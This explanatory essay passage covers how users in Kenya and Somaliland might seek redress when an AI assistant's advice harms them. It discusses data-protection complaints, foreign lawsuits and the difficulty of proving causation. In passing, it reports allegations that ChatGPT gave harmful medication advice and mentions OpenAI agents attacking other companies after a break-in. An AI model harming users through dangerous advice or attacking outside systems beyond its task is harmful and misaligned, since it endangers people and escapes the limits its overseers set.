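In 2026, Kenyan Senator Karen Nyamu introduced a bill to create an AI commissioner. iAfrica reports that the commissioner could have investigated complaints about AI, imposed penalties and required companies to change their algorithms. A Senate committee rejected the bill in October, fearing that its penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). In December the committee recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

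A Kenyan user can already complain to the Data Protection Commissioner if the problem involves her personal data. In one case, a woman received another customer's bank statements for nearly three years while her own notifications went missing. The commissioner ordered Diamond Trust Bank and its Ugandan subsidiary to pay her 500,000 shillings (about $3,900), according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). A user whose conversations with an assistant leaked might have a similar claim, but one whom the assistant told the wrong dose of a medicine probably wouldn't, because that error didn't involve her personal data.

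Few complaints to the commissioner lead to compensation. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports 184 compensation orders (about 2% of complaints) and 84 negotiated settlements from 9,061 complaints since the law passed in 2019, though some complaints must have been unfounded, still pending or settled with a different remedy. The process also takes time. In ODPC's *Tuma Cash vs Anderson* (2026), the commissioner's office received a complaint on 10 December 2025 and wrote to the other side six weeks later.

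Someone outside the United States can also try the provider's home courts. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit that a Chinese woman's parents filed in California in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive. An American lawyer may take a case over a death in the hope of a large award, but is unlikely to take one for a Kenyan farmer who has lost $200 worth of maize.

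In Hargeysa a user could go to the police, the courts or an elder, but all three have little power over a company in San Francisco. Jama could raise $110 because Abdi had relatives nearby, but OpenAI has no clan in Somaliland for an elder to approach. If a local clinic or phone company offers the assistant, an elder can find its owners, so it may be the only party a user can realistically get anything from. The clinic or phone company should know this before it signs a contract under which the AI provider pays for nothing.

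### Proving a claim

Whoever hears the complaint, the user needs a record of what the assistant told her, evidence that its answer caused the harm, and a quantifiable loss. Muna had a strong case on all three, but other users have a harder time proving them.

| Claim | Record | Evidence of cause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muna's flour | Zaad transfer, but no written order | Abdi received the money and sent no flour | $195 |
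| Misdirected bank statements | The statements themselves | The bank sent them | Mostly distress, so the commissioner had to set a figure |
| Winters's blood clots | Dated messages | His doctors blamed immobility, but he also chose to follow the advice | His job and home, as well as his health |
| A farmer's ruined maize | Perhaps none, if an adviser read the answer aloud | Pests or weather could also explain it | The harvest he might have had |

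Even Muna's record was incomplete. She could use it to disprove Abdi's first story, that she had sent nothing, but not his second, that she had sent the money for something else. Chat logs are more complete because they contain the question as well as the answer. But if only the provider has the log, the user depends on the provider to hand it over. Kenya's data protection law may help, because it gives people a right of access to their personal information. It is safer for the user to save the conversation, with the date and the model's name, on the day she acts on it.

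A log can also show that the assistant did something its maker considered wrong. In a suit over a fatal overdose, the family argues that ChatGPT's personal advice on doses went against OpenAI's own safety metrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. A family in Kenya could similarly argue that a clinic's assistant broke the clinic's written rules for it.

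Businesses may find it easier to count their losses. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI over court papers that a woman wrote with ChatGPT's help after she settled a case with the insurer. Nippon Life counts at least 44 filings, according to the National Law Review. Each is a public document, and Nippon Life's lawyers presumably billed it for answering them. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, and it can point out that the woman chose to file the papers.

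Cause is usually the hardest to prove. Courts in civil cases generally ask whether something more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose that a share *a* of farmers who follow some bad advice lose their crop, compared with a share *b* of similar farmers who don't. If nothing else distinguishes one ruined farmer from another, the chance that the advice caused a particular loss is

(*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*

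The chance that the advice caused a particular farmer's loss is above one half only if the advice more than doubles the risk. If 35 of 100 farmers who follow the advice lose their crop, and 20 of them would have lost it anyway, the advice has ruined 15 harvests. But for each of the 35 farmers, the chance that the advice was to blame is only 15 ÷ 35, or 43%, so all of them could lose in court. A regulator or an attorney general who looks at the whole group can see the 15 extra losses, but only if somebody has collected the figures.

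### What complaints change

The prospect of complaints can make a company more careful, but it often puts little pressure on the provider of an AI assistant. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1,000 users $200 each. A fifth of them realise that the assistant was at fault, a tenth of those complain, and one complaint in 20 succeeds. The provider then pays one person $200 for an error that cost its users $200,000. Fines for each violation and orders to change a product can make up some of this difference, but in Somaliland nobody can impose them.

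OpenAI seems to respond to legal pressure. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, California's attorney general said he was "encouraged" by the steps the company had taken. Fourteen months later he was suing the company over a different problem. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. California hadn't sued yet, but a coalition of state attorneys general was already demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI also had good business reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, so it is hard to say how much the threat of a lawsuit contributed.

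A provider can also protect itself from lawsuits without improving its answers, most easily by telling users to see a doctor after every medical question. This might have helped Winters, but it wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

In Ghana, a complaints number on its own made shop agents more honest, but customers thought no better of them. Zaad's customers, by contrast, trusted Telesom partly because it resolved their problems. With an AI assistant, such trust could be misplaced, because a provider that promptly refunds a $20 subscription after a bad medical answer may please the user without making the next answer any safer.

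News of a lawsuit reaches many more people than a refund does. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär treats Winters's case as an example of overtrust and warns that people may trust a system too little after it makes a mistake. One lawsuit doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives bad medical advice, but readers can learn from the allegations, for example, to be warier when an assistant keeps explaining away symptoms over a long conversation.

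Investigators can sometimes supply the missing numbers. California alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Customers could not have discovered this themselves. People in Kenya and Somaliland can also read these figures, although neither government could have forced OpenAI to reveal them.
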